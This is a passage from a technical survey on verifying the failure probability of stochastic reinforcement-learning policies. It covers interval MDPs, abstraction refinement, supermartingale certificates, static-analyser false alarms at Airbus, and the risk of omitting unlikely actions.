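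The first problem was a bouncing ball that an agent can hit with a paddle to keep it moving. The ball loses a tenth of its energy at each bounce, and the policy fails if the ball stops. Starting from the larger of two regions, with a horizon of 20 steps, rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0.63 on the failure probability. Octagons with merging gave a bound of 0, so the 0.63 was entirely due to over-approximation. These runs took 30 and 33 minutes. Without merging, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes.

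The proof for the ball shows little about the policy. A softmax policy can take either action in every state, so a failure probability of exactly zero means that no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps.

In the second problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. At each step, the policy speeds up or slows down the rear car, and it fails if that car catches up with the one ahead. The cars start between 3 and 10 metres apart, with the rear car's initial speed between 26 and 32 metres per second. The table gives the bounds for a horizon of seven steps.

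| Shape | Interval width threshold | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |

All six bounds apply to the same policy, so its failure probability is at most 0.031, and at least 0.589 of the first bound was excess. Changing to octagons from the setting in the first row took only a minute longer and removed most of the excess. A lower threshold reduced the bound further but nearly tripled the running time. Shapes with directions chosen to fit the policy's decision boundaries did worse than octagons, giving a bound of 0.53 with merging and a threshold of 0.5. Bacci and Parker suspect that these shapes grouped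 together large areas of the state space, which eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

The third problem was to balance a pendulum using three actions. Over six steps, the bound was 0.057 with or without merging, and runs with a lower threshold exceeded the time limit. In all three problems, the verifier spent most of its time building the interval MDP.

### Policies trained on groups of states

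In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the optimisation problems by dividing the continuous state space into a finite number of "decision units" and training the network on these units instead of on individual states. In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang describes the general approach, which a group at East China Normal University developed.

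The policy then has the same action probabilities everywhere in a unit, so the verifier can obtain them exactly by querying the network once per unit, without knowing its weights or structure. The action probabilities no longer need intervals, so a plain MDP is enough, as in MOSAIC.

The model is still an over-approximation, because a group of states can spread over several units as it moves. For example, if x lies between 0 and 0.5 and the speed between 7 and 7.5, going forward takes the shuttle to an x between 7 and 8. That range covers two half-metre units, and the verifier has to consider both. Yang and colleagues reuse abstract states based on the decision units, so the model grows more slowly. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons, with less computation, than the previous best method.

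However, the method applies only to policies trained in this way, so it can't verify an existing network that responds to every small change in its input. The units also limit how precisely the policy can act. Finer units would help, but dividing each of four state variables into 100 parts already produces 100 million units. A verifier only has to query those that the system can reach, though.

### Randomness in the environment

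Intervals can also describe a random environment. Suppose a vehicle's position x lies between 0 and 1, and at the next step the wind shifts it by a random amount with a standard normal distribution. The probability of moving beyond 2 is 0.023 from x = 0 and 0.159 from x = 1, so the transition's probability interval is [0.023, 0.159].

If the distribution of the wind is unknown, a verifier can estimate the intervals from recorded data. The intervals then contain the true probabilities only with a stated confidence, and any bound the verifier derives from them holds only with that confidence. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) takes this approach with factored interval MDPs, which describe the parts of a state separately instead of treating each combination of parts as a single unit.

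A simple example shows how this can give better bounds. Suppose the wind pushes a drone left or right and, independently, up or down. The probabilities of "left" and "up" are each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the drone crashes if it goes left and up or right and down. If p is the probability of "left" and q that of "up", the crash probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is at most 0.52. An ordinary interval MDP has one interval for each of the four combinations, from 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. The two safe combinations must have a total probability of at least 0.32, so the model allows a crash probability of up to 0.68. This bound is looser because the intervals don't capture the independence of the two directions.

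Nazeri and Soudjani compared their method with a leading method based on ordinary interval MDPs, on tasks that included swinging up a pendulum and steering a robot with four state variables. Their method's guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of success were up to 25 percentage points higher, and it used up to 23 times less memory.

### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

Even if every interval is as narrow as possible, the final bound can be loose, because robust value iteration chooses the worst probabilities separately in each abstract state and at each step. These worst cases may never occur together in one run of the real policy.

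Suppose the robot on the ledge steps off with probability 0.002 at each of ten steps around a corner and with probability 0.0005 at each of the other 90. Its failure probability is about 0.063. If the verifier treats the whole ledge as one abstract state, it uses a probability of 0.002 at every step and gets 0.181. Treating the corner as a separate abstract state removes this overestimate.

Separating the places doesn't help if the same hidden quantity affects both. Suppose a robot carries a load across two bridges. The load m is between 0 and 1 and stays the same throughout the run. The robot falls off the first bridge with probability 0.2m, because a heavy load makes it unsteady, and off the second with probability 0.2(1 − m), because a light robot is easily blown away there. The total failure probability is

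1 − (1 − 0.2m)(1 − 0.2(1 − m)) = 0.2 − 0.04m(1 − m),

which is never above 0.2. But each bridge has an interval from 0 to 0.2, so robust value iteration assumes a heavy load on the first bridge and a light one on the second. This gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the verifier divides the loads into ten equal ranges and keeps track of the range throughout the run, the bound falls to 0.216, but the model needs up to ten times as many abstract states.

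Rectangularity is the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption makes efficient computation possible, because the standard recursive algorithms for MDPs still work with small changes. Suilen and colleagues cite a result for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. If the set of possible probabilities is convex, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time under rectangularity, but is NP-hard in general when the probabilities in different states depend on each other.

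A verifier could instead require each state to keep the same probabilities whenever the system returns to it. Suilen and colleagues report that, in models with rectangularity for each state and action, this doesn't change the result for maximising rewards, and that a similar result holds for reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. So with no time limit, this requirement wouldn't tighten the bound. In the bridge example, the robot visits each bridge only once, and the excess comes from treating the two bridges as independent.

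### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale certificate bounds the failure probability without following the system step by step. It is a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

If these conditions hold, the probability of ever failing from a state s is at most V(s). Suppose each run stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The expected value of V then never rises, so after any number of steps it is still at most V(s). V is at least 1 for runs that have failed and at least 0 for the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having failed. The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never higher than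 its current one.

In the four-cell world with the pit in B, let V be 1 in B and 0 in C, where the agent stays forever. In A, the third condition requires

0.06 · 1 + 0.24 · 0 + 0.70 · V(A) ≤ V(A),

so V(A) must be at least 0.2. The smallest valid certificate gives exactly the true failure probability with no time limit. V(A) = 0.5 also meets the condition, but it gives a looser bound.

Certificates can cover infinitely many states at once. Take the agent on an endless line that moves away from its goal with probability 2/3 and closer with probability 1/3, and put a pit in place of the goal. Let V be 1/2ⁿ when the agent is n steps away. The expected value after one step is

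(2/3) · 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3) · 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2ⁿ,

so the third condition holds at every distance. An agent that starts ten steps away therefore falls into the pit with probability at most 1/1,024, however long it walks.

The robot on the ledge eventually falls with probability 1, so no certificate can give a bound below 1 without a time limit. For a finite horizon, the condition on V can be weakened to let its expected value rise by up to c per step, and the probability of failing within k steps is then at most V(s) + kc. For the original robot, which steps off with probability 0.001, V can be 0 on the ledge and 1 after a fall, with c = 0.001. Over 100 steps, this gives a bound of 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.095.

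A certificate can also depend on the number of steps left. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses such certificates for reach-avoid requirements, under which the system has to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. These certificates give a lower bound on the probability of success. On the ledge, the function 1 − 0.999ᵏ, where k is the number of steps left, is a time-varying certificate that equals the failure probability exactly.

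Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult when the policy is a neural network. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading approach as training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier checks whether this network meets the conditions throughout the state space. If it finds states where they fail, the network is trained further on these counterexamples and checked again until it passes. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together for continuous-time systems. Its certificates guarantee a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β for a β the user chooses in advance, so a 99.9% guarantee requires β = 1,000.

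A verifier can again use probability intervals to check the third condition for a stochastic policy over a whole box of states. Suppose that in the four-cell world the probability of moving from A to the pit is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.07, and that of moving to C between 0.20 and 0.28. In the worst case, these are 0.07 and 0.20. The condition becomes 0.07 + 0.73 · V(A) ≤ V(A), so V(A) must be at least 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26. The intervals raise the bound from 0.2 to about 0.26, and the new bound still holds for runs of any length.

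Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) note in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that methods based on martingales often need less computation than following probabilities over a long horizon, but controllers designed with them can be unnecessarily cautious. The search for a certificate can fail even when the policy is safe, because the second network is too small to represent a suitable function, training did not find one, or the verifier's bounds are too coarse to confirm that the conditions hold.

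## False alarms and how they are found and removed

When an over-approximation violates a requirement, the verifier raises an alarm. Engineers may call that alarm false for any of three reasons, but a better analysis can remove only two of them.

The unsafe path that a verifier finds may be impossible in the real system. For example, a verifier that uses boxes puts the shuttle at x = 12.5, beyond the end of the track, although the shuttle cannot get past x = 10. Impossible paths can also add to the computed failure probability, and they account for all of the 0.63 bound on the bouncing ball.

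An alarm can also be false when the paths are possible but have a lower combined probability than the verifier computed. The robot that carries a load across two bridges can fall off either of them, but its failure probability is at most 0.2, while the computed bound is 0.36. The alarm is false if the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.3, but correct if the requirement is that the robot never fails.

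A path may also be possible but extremely unlikely, such as the path to the pit in the four-cell world when the policy takes UP one time in a billion. If the requirement is that the policy never reaches the pit, this alarm is correct too, and no refinement will remove it. The alarm can be removed only by relaxing the requirement to allow reaching the pit with probability at most p, and then calculating that probability.

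### The refinement loop

To find out whether an alarm is false, a verifier can check its counterexample against the real system. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, made this check part of an automatic loop:

1. Group the real states into abstract states and check the requirement on the resulting model.
2. If the model meets the requirement, so does the real system, and the verifier stops.
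3. Otherwise, look for a real run that follows the abstract counterexample. If there is one, report it and stop.
4. If there is none, the counterexample is spurious. Split an abstract state so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 1.

One example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow and must always turn red again. The abstract model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", so a change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The model can repeat that step forever, which gives a counterexample that never occurs in the real system. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the counterexample, and the requirement can then be proved.

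For a longer counterexample, the verifier follows the real runs from the start until none can continue, then splits the abstract state where they stop. The split separates the states that real runs reach from those that made the next step look possible. There are usually several such splits, and finding the one that gives the smallest model is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that finds a reasonably good one. They tried the loop on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which was too large for the model checkers they had used before. After three refinements, the program found a subtle error in the design.

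Some splits only postpone a false alarm. Suppose a verifier halves the shuttle's range of speeds. It can then prove the slower half safe for unlimited time, because the shuttle moves forward only from positions below 4.5 and so can't reach 12 at a speed of 7.5 or less. For the faster half, the false alarm moves from the fourth step to the eighth. Further halving only delays it more, because boxes still lose the link between position and speed.

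Predicate abstraction can keep that link. It groups states by which conditions, called predicates, they satisfy, and a predicate can involve several variables. In the shuttle example, the predicates x − v ≤ 2 and x − v ≥ −2 describe where the shuttle is after a forward move, just as the octagons did. These predicates remove the false alarm at every step.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The same loop can verify a single decision of a neural network. Li and colleagues built a branch-and-bound verifier that uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split.

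For the shuttle's network, linear relaxation with a slope of α = 0 gives m ≥ 0.5 − x/2. Over a box, a linear bound is always lowest at a corner, so the verifier can find the worst point without searching. Here that point is x = 2, where the bound is −0.5 and seems to allow BACK. Running the network at x = 2 gives m = 2.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

The verifier then compares the relaxed neurons with the real ones at that point. The relaxation used 0 for h₁, whose true value is 3, but its value for h₂ was correct, so the verifier should split h₁. Where x is at least −1, h₁ equals x + 1 and the bound on m rises to 1. Where x is below −1, both neurons output zero and m is 1.5, so a single split is enough to rule out BACK.

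Other methods choose which neurons to split by the width of their input range or by their average influence on the result, but these measures can lead to the wrong choice. In Li and colleagues' example, the error at the counterexample is 1 for a neuron with a wide input range and 2 for one with a narrow range, so splitting the narrow neuron removes twice as much error.

The order in which a verifier examines the resulting subproblems also affects its speed. Zhang and colleagues give priority to those that seem most likely to contain a real counterexample, based on how often the verifier has already split them and how badly their bounds violate the requirement. On 690 problems with image classifiers, their tool was up to 25 times faster than earlier methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. It helped most when the network violated the requirement, because the search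 ends once the verifier finds one real counterexample. To prove a network safe, the verifier has to deal with every subproblem, whatever the order.

### Counterexamples made of many paths

One path is enough to refute the requirement that a failure never happens, but it may take many paths to refute the requirement that its probability is at most p. Suppose the robot on the ledge, which falls with probability 0.001 at each step, must have a probability of at most 0.05 of falling within 100 steps. The true probability is about 0.095, so the requirement fails, but each path on which the robot falls has a probability of at most 0.001. The smallest counterexample consists of 52 paths, in which the robot falls at step 1, step 2 and so on up to step 52. Their total probability is about 0.051.

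Checking these paths one at a time isn't enough, because they may need different starting states. Suppose a robot starts with either a heavy or a light load, and the verifier treats both as one abstract state. A barrier sends the robot to the north bridge or the south bridge with equal probability. The north bridge collapses under a heavy robot, and the wind blows a light one off the south bridge. Both falls are possible, and each has probability 0.5, so the abstract model gives a failure probability of 1. But a heavy robot is safe on the south bridge and a light one is safe on the north, so the real probability is 0.5 for either load.

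In *Probabilistic CEGAR*, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang extended counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) to counterexamples that contain many paths. Their verifier lists the unsafe paths of the abstract counterexample, starting with the most probable, and discards the impossible ones. For each remaining path, it works out which starting states allow it. A solver then searches for the starting state whose allowed paths have the greatest total probability.

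Let r be this total and u the probability of all the unsafe abstract paths not yet listed. If r is greater than p, the counterexample is real. If r + u is at most p, it is spurious, because the unlisted paths could not raise the total above p. Otherwise, the verifier has to list more paths. For example, if p = 0.3, r = 0.25 and u = 0.10, then r + u is 0.35 and the verifier has to continue. If listing more paths reduces u to 0.03 and raises r only to 0.26, then r + u is 0.29 and the counterexample is spurious.

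Hermanns and colleagues tested the refinement loop on models of communication protocols. On a wireless network model with 12.6 million states, the loop took 306 seconds and PRISM took 2,024. On a smaller model of a file transfer protocol, where most details affected the result, the loop took 91 seconds and PRISM took 26. The loop could also handle infinitely many states, and it checked one requirement for files of any length above 16 in a few seconds. Wherever PRISM could compute the exact probability, the loop's upper bound matched it.

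### Adding a neural policy

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) applies this approach to neural network policies. The policy always takes the action with the highest score and the environment responds at random, whereas in Bacci and Parker's 2022 setting the policy was random and the environment deterministic. The environment may also leave some outcomes open without giving probabilities, in which case the verifier assumes the worst case. There is no limit on the number of steps.

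The verifier starts with one predicate that separates unsafe states from all others. It includes an action in an abstract state only if the network chooses that action in at least one of the real states there. It checks this by passing an exact encoding of the network to a solver.

An abstract counterexample can then be spurious in four ways:

| | Because of the environment | Because of the policy |
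|---|---|---|
| A single path | The environment does not allow the path | The environment allows it, but the policy takes a different action somewhere along it |
| A set of paths | No starting state allows enough of the paths | Some starting state would, but not with the actions the policy takes |

A single path can be spurious because of the policy. Suppose an abstract state covers an area near a pit, and the network turns the robot away from the pit everywhere in that area except one corner, which the robot never enters. Because of that corner, the abstract model includes a step into the pit, but a robot that follows the policy never takes that step. The verifier therefore adds predicates that separate the corner from the positions the robot does reach. These predicates approximate the boundary between the regions where the network chooses different actions.

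The two bridges can also illustrate a set of paths. Suppose that both bridges hold any robot that walks and neither holds one that runs. In this environment, a robot with either load can fall from either bridge. But if the network runs across the north bridge only with a heavy load and across the south bridge only with a light one, the failure probability is still 0.5. The verifier finds a starting state for each path and adds predicates that separate these states. If the two loads are 2 and 9 kilograms, the new predicate is "the load is at most 2 kilograms".

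The whole algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the maximum failure probability of the abstract model. If it is at most p, return "safe".
2. List unsafe paths from the most probable downwards until their total exceeds p. If the environment does not allow one of them, refine the model.
3. Find the largest total probability that the environment allows from one starting state. If it is too low, either list more paths or refine the model.
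4. Check that the policy allows each path in the set that gave this total. If not, refine the model.
5. Check that the policy allows all of these paths from one starting state. If so, return "unsafe". If not, refine the model.

The checks that involve the network come last because they are the most expensive.

A "safe" verdict is correct because the abstract model contains all the real behaviour, and an "unsafe" verdict is correct because the verifier has found real paths that start in the same state, follow the policy and have a total probability above p. The last check can miss a real counterexample because it tries only one set of paths, and another set might have passed. The verifier then refines the model when it could have stopped, which takes extra time but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict.

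Vinzent and colleagues show that the algorithm terminates because each counterexample takes finitely many steps to analyse and the number of refinements is finite. Finitely many paths are enough to exceed p, and after that the verifier stops adding paths once their probability falls below 10⁻⁵. This cut-off affects only the decision to refine, so the upper bound still covers the less likely paths. Each refinement separates at least two real states that shared an abstract state, and there are finitely many real states because every variable is a whole number within fixed limits. In the worst case, the verifier ends up with one abstract state per real state, and the model is exact. Their test problems have far too many states for that, so guaranteed termination doesn't mean a run will finish in a reasonable time.

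### Results for 32 test cases

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, the agent moves blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, and it fails if too many blocks are on the table. In a sliding-tile puzzle, tiles may slip into forbidden positions. In Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

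The tool searched for the failure probability by raising and lowering p in steps of 0.05. It kept a lower bound from real paths and an upper bound from the abstract model, and stopped when these were at most 0.05 apart or when it reached its limit of 12 hours or 4 gigabytes of memory.

The tool finished 16 of the 32 test cases. For one Blocksworld policy with 64 neurons per layer, it took 7,553 seconds to show that the failure probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19. The upper bound of 0.19 was the lowest in the study, so the tool did not prove any policy safe by standards such as those for cars or aircraft. In ten of the other finished cases, the lower bound was at least 0.95, so the policy almost certainly fails if the open outcomes turn out badly. In the remaining five, the lower bound was between 0.25 and 0.41.

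Of the 16 unfinished cases, five ended with bounds on the worst-case failure probability that were less than 0.3 apart. Ten, including all four Transport cases, ended with a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 1. The policies in these ten cases fail at least a tenth of the time in the worst case, but the upper bound adds no information because no probability can exceed 1.

Long lists of paths were one obstacle. In eight cases the verifier had to collect more than 10,000 paths for a single counterexample, and six of those runs did not finish. Policies that discard unavailable actions before choosing one were also harder to verify. This filter makes learning easier but complicates the model, and the tool failed to finish 9 of 13 cases with it, compared with 7 of 19 without it.

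The step-by-step search for a bound starts with low values of p and keeps the predicates it finds along the way. It usually took little longer than checking a single value of p, and sometimes it worked better. For one policy, the direct check of "at most 0.5" reached the resource limit, while the step-by-step search proved the same bound in 2,056 seconds.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, on the same problems. These checkers could solve only one case, which took Storm 180 seconds and the new tool less than 80. The comparison favours the new tool because the others have no built-in support for neural networks, so the researchers had to rewrite each network as part of the environment model and, for some of the checkers, round its values.

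### What false alarms cost in ordinary software

False alarms have been a problem for much longer in static analysers, which examine a program's code without running it. Astrée is a sound analyser that checks C programs for errors such as division by zero and numbers too large for their format. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

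Astrée did much better on flight software. In 2003 it proved in 80 minutes that the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's primary flight control program contained no such errors, and it raised no false alarms. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), it later analysed the control code of the larger A380 in 14 hours, again with no false alarms.

Removing every false alarm can take a lot of work. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how they did it at Airbus for a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code repeated throughout the program. To finish its analysis of loops, Astrée sometimes widens an interval by more than the program requires, and it did this too often for this code. Airbus couldn't fix this alone, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which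 reduced the number of alarms to 327.

Most of the remaining alarms involved a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée did not keep track of which entries were neighbours, so it allowed for a difference of zero. The engineers set it to analyse each position in the table separately, which left only 11 alarms. This is the same remedy as splitting an abstract state, except that people found where to split.

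At least one of those 11 alarms was real. The program checked two inputs and then divided by their sum, but the inputs could change between the check and the division. An engineer used to false alarms might easily have dismissed this alarm.

Dismissing an alarm can also hide other errors. Astrée assumes that a possible error would stop the program, so after that point it analyses only the runs in which the error did not occur. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that writes to position i of a four-element array, where i may be as high as 10, and then divides by x, which was set to 1. Astrée warns about the array but not about the division, even though writing outside the array could overwrite x with 0. The division is safe only if the warning about the array is false, so the engineers had to investigate every alarm.

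These results depend on adapting the analyser to one family of programs. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to the program can bring back more false alarms than engineers can remove. An extension of Astrée to concurrent programs was less precise. ANR's *INS* reports that, after four years of development, the extension could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, "albeit with many alarms".

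Outside aviation, few companies can spend this much effort on each alarm. *A few billion lines of code later*, by the developers of the commercial bug-finding tool Coverity, reports that once more than about 30% of a tool's reports are false, people start to ignore the tool and miss the real bugs it finds. Users also label complicated real bugs as false because they don't understand them, which lowers their trust further.

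### Unsound by design

An analyser can be faster and raise fewer false alarms if it gives up soundness by ignoring some of a program's possible behaviour. *In Defense of Soundiness (2015)* argues that practical tools for analysing whole programs already do this. They over-approximate most of a programming language but deliberately leave out a few features that are hard to analyse. The article calls such tools "soundy" and says researchers should state openly what their tools leave out.

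*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* tested how unsound assumptions affected Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, on six open-source projects. Clousot analysed 33% of the methods (the units of code that make up such programs) soundly. It made unsound assumptions in analysing the rest, and between 2% and 26% of the methods violated these assumptions when the researchers ran the programs. The researchers inspected these methods by hand and found no errors that Clousot had missed because of its assumptions, so the unsoundness did little harm to bug-finding in these projects.

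Unsound tools still raise false alarms, as Haldar notes in a summary of experience with Coverity and with FindBugs at Google. FindBugs found many bugs, but few were serious, partly because code reviews and tests had already caught most of the serious ones.

Defenders of sound analysis reply that analysers of real programs do not have to be unsound. Frama-C's *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013) takes this position, while acknowledging "plenty of false positives" in its own analysis of a widely used compression library. The École Normale Supérieure calls the search for the most frequent bugs "static testing", reserves the word "verification" for proving that there are no bugs, and considers soundness a minimum requirement for safety-critical software.

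Another objection is that when an unsound analysis finds no errors, it's hard to say what it has established. *On quantifying the degree of unsoundness of static analyses* (2018) proposes describing the unsoundness mathematically, so that people can state precisely what such a result shows. It may be unclear how to measure the program behaviour that an analyser ignores. But a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action, so a verifier that leaves out unlikely paths can calculate an upper bound on their total probability and add it to the failure probability it computes for the remaining paths.

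## When unlikely actions may be left out

It is tempting to skip the last step and ignore unlikely actions altogether. The argument for doing so runs as follows, where δ is a small cut-off such as 0.001:

1. Some level of risk is acceptable.
2. An action with a probability below δ adds less risk than that.
3. The probability will still be below δ when the policy is in use.
4. So the verifier can treat the action as impossible.

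Accepting some risk is reasonable. But small probabilities add up over many decisions, and they can change after deployment.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

A verifier that counts every conceivable failure as certain may produce a useless result, such as the induced MDP's upper bound of 1 for the robot on the ledge.

Aviation has official thresholds. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, sets them according to how bad a failure would be:

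| Class of failure | Typical effect on people aboard | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the 10⁻⁹ figure. The overall target is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

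The FAA calls these numbers guidelines and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is improbable enough. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A policy that could crash an aircraft by sampling one bad action seems unlikely to satisfy that rule, however improbable that action is.

### How small probabilities add up

A cut-off for individual decisions has to be much lower than the acceptable risk per hour. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and a single bad action causes a crash. If the acceptable risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability of a bad action can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. For a softmax policy with two actions, the bad action's score must then be at least about 31 below the good one's.

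Risk also accumulates over runs. If each run fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, the probability of at least one failure in a million runs is about 63%. The owner of one robot may accept a one-in-a-million risk of failure per day, but a company with a million such robots should expect about one failure a day.

The number of actions matters too. If a policy has 1,000 unsafe actions with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, it takes one of them in 1% of its decisions. The cut-off should therefore apply to the total probability of all the actions left out in a state.

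### Adversaries and changed conditions

A policy can have a low average probability of unsafe actions and still be dangerous in some states. Suppose a delivery robot behaves safely except at one kind of doorway, where it takes an unsafe action with probability 0.01. If it comes to such a doorway once in 10,000 decisions, its average probability of an unsafe action is one in a million. But someone who wants it to fail can put it in front of that doorway repeatedly. After 100 attempts, the probability of at least one unsafe action is 63%.

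If a cut-off holds in every state, rather than on average, an adversary gains nothing by choosing the state. The cut-off doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the calculation must also include a realistic figure for that number.

Probabilities can shift without an adversary. When a policy chooses between two actions and one has probability 0.001, that action's score is about 6.9 below the other's. Doubling the softmax temperature effectively halves this difference and raises the probability to 0.031. The probability that the robot on the ledge falls within 100 steps would then rise from 0.095 to 0.96.

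When the estimates come from test runs, a change in the environment can have a similar effect. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to calculate upper and lower bounds on how often a policy violates its safety constraints, assuming that these runs are representative of deployment. They say one reason the two bounds may be far apart is that the policy meets different states in training and in deployment. To address this, they train the policy further on generated states whose safety is still uncertain.

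### Adding the omitted probability to the bound

A verifier can leave out unlikely actions and keep its guarantee if it adds their probability to the result. Suppose that in every state the omitted actions have a total probability of at most δ. Let q be the maximum failure probability over k steps in the model without them. Then the real failure probability is at most

q + kδ.

This is because the failing runs fall into two groups. Runs without an omitted action also exist in the smaller model, and their total probability is at most q. Runs with an omitted action have a total probability of at most kδ, because the policy takes such an action with probability at most δ at each of k steps, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent (the union bound).

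On the ledge, the verifier omits OFF, so only FORWARD remains and q = 0. Reporting 0 would be wrong, but adding 100 × 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1, just above the true value of 0.095. This is enough to prove the requirement "at most 0.1", which was not possible with the induced MDP.

The verifier can also send the omitted probability to a special failure state and solve the resulting model. It then counts an omitted action only where the policy might take it. On the ledge this gives exactly 0.095, because OFF really is fatal. If OFF were possible at only ten of the 100 steps, the result would be about 0.01.

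Both versions count every omitted action as a failure, which may be too pessimistic. With the railing that catches the robot nine times out of ten, the true failure probability is about 0.01, but the sum is still 0.1. The induced MDP's bound is much looser, at 0.99997.

For continuous actions, the verifier can omit the tails of the distribution if it adds their probability to its bound. For example, if a car's steering angle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°, it deviates from its mean by more than 8° with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision. At 36,000 decisions an hour, omitting these deviations adds about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to the bound for each hour of driving.

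For a fixed cut-off, the added term grows with the horizon. With δ = 0.001, it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, which makes the bound useless. A longer horizon therefore needs a lower cut-off, and with no time limit, no constant cut-off above zero works.

The sum stays small over an unlimited run only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. *RECREG* (2026) uses such a sum for a learning agent with a safe backup policy. The agent may take its own action at step i only if the backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the failure probability below a tolerance εᵢ. The failure probability of the whole run is then below the sum of the tolerances up to the last step where the agent took its own action. A constant tolerance of 0.001 gives a sum of 0.1 after 100 steps. If the tolerance starts at 0.001 and halves at every step, the sum never exceeds 0.002, but the agent can soon take almost no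 risk.

### Exploring only the likely states

A verifier can omit whole regions that the system rarely enters, instead of omitting actions. *Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) defines an ε-core of an MDP as a set of states that the system leaves with probability less than ε over an entire run, however the actions are chosen.

One example is a flight during which cosmic radiation may flip a bit in the computer's memory, with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The recovery procedure has many states and would take a lot of work to model. But even if every bit flip caused a crash, the probability of a crash would rise by no more than 10⁻¹⁰. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the verifier can leave out the recovery procedure.

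Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that an ε-core is enough to compute the maximum probability of reaching any given set of states with an error below ε. The verifier computes the maximum probability of reaching those states without leaving the core. The true maximum is at least this large and exceeds it by less than ε, so adding ε to the computed value gives an upper bound on a failure probability.

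Finding the smallest core is hard, since even deciding whether a core of a given size exists is NP-complete. Their algorithm looks for a reasonably small one. For each state, it keeps an upper bound on the probability of reaching unexplored territory:

1. Set the bound to 1 for every state.
2. Simulate a path, favouring successors that are likely and have a high bound, and add its states to the explored set.
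3. Go back along the path and update each state's bound to the weighted average of its successors' bounds, under the worst action.
4. Stop when the bound for the initial state is below ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose a flight either has a bit flip, with probability 10⁻¹⁰, or lands normally. The first simulated path ends with a landing, from which no unexplored state is reachable, so the bound there falls to 0. The bound for the initial state becomes 10⁻¹⁰ · 1 + (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) · 0 = 10⁻¹⁰, and the algorithm stops after one path. The simulations only determine which states the algorithm explores, so the final bound is proven rather than statistically estimated.

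If an available action keeps the system in its current state, each update can reuse that state's bound of 1, so the bound never falls. The algorithm therefore finds groups of states in which the system can stay forever, merges each into one state and considers only the actions that lead out of it.

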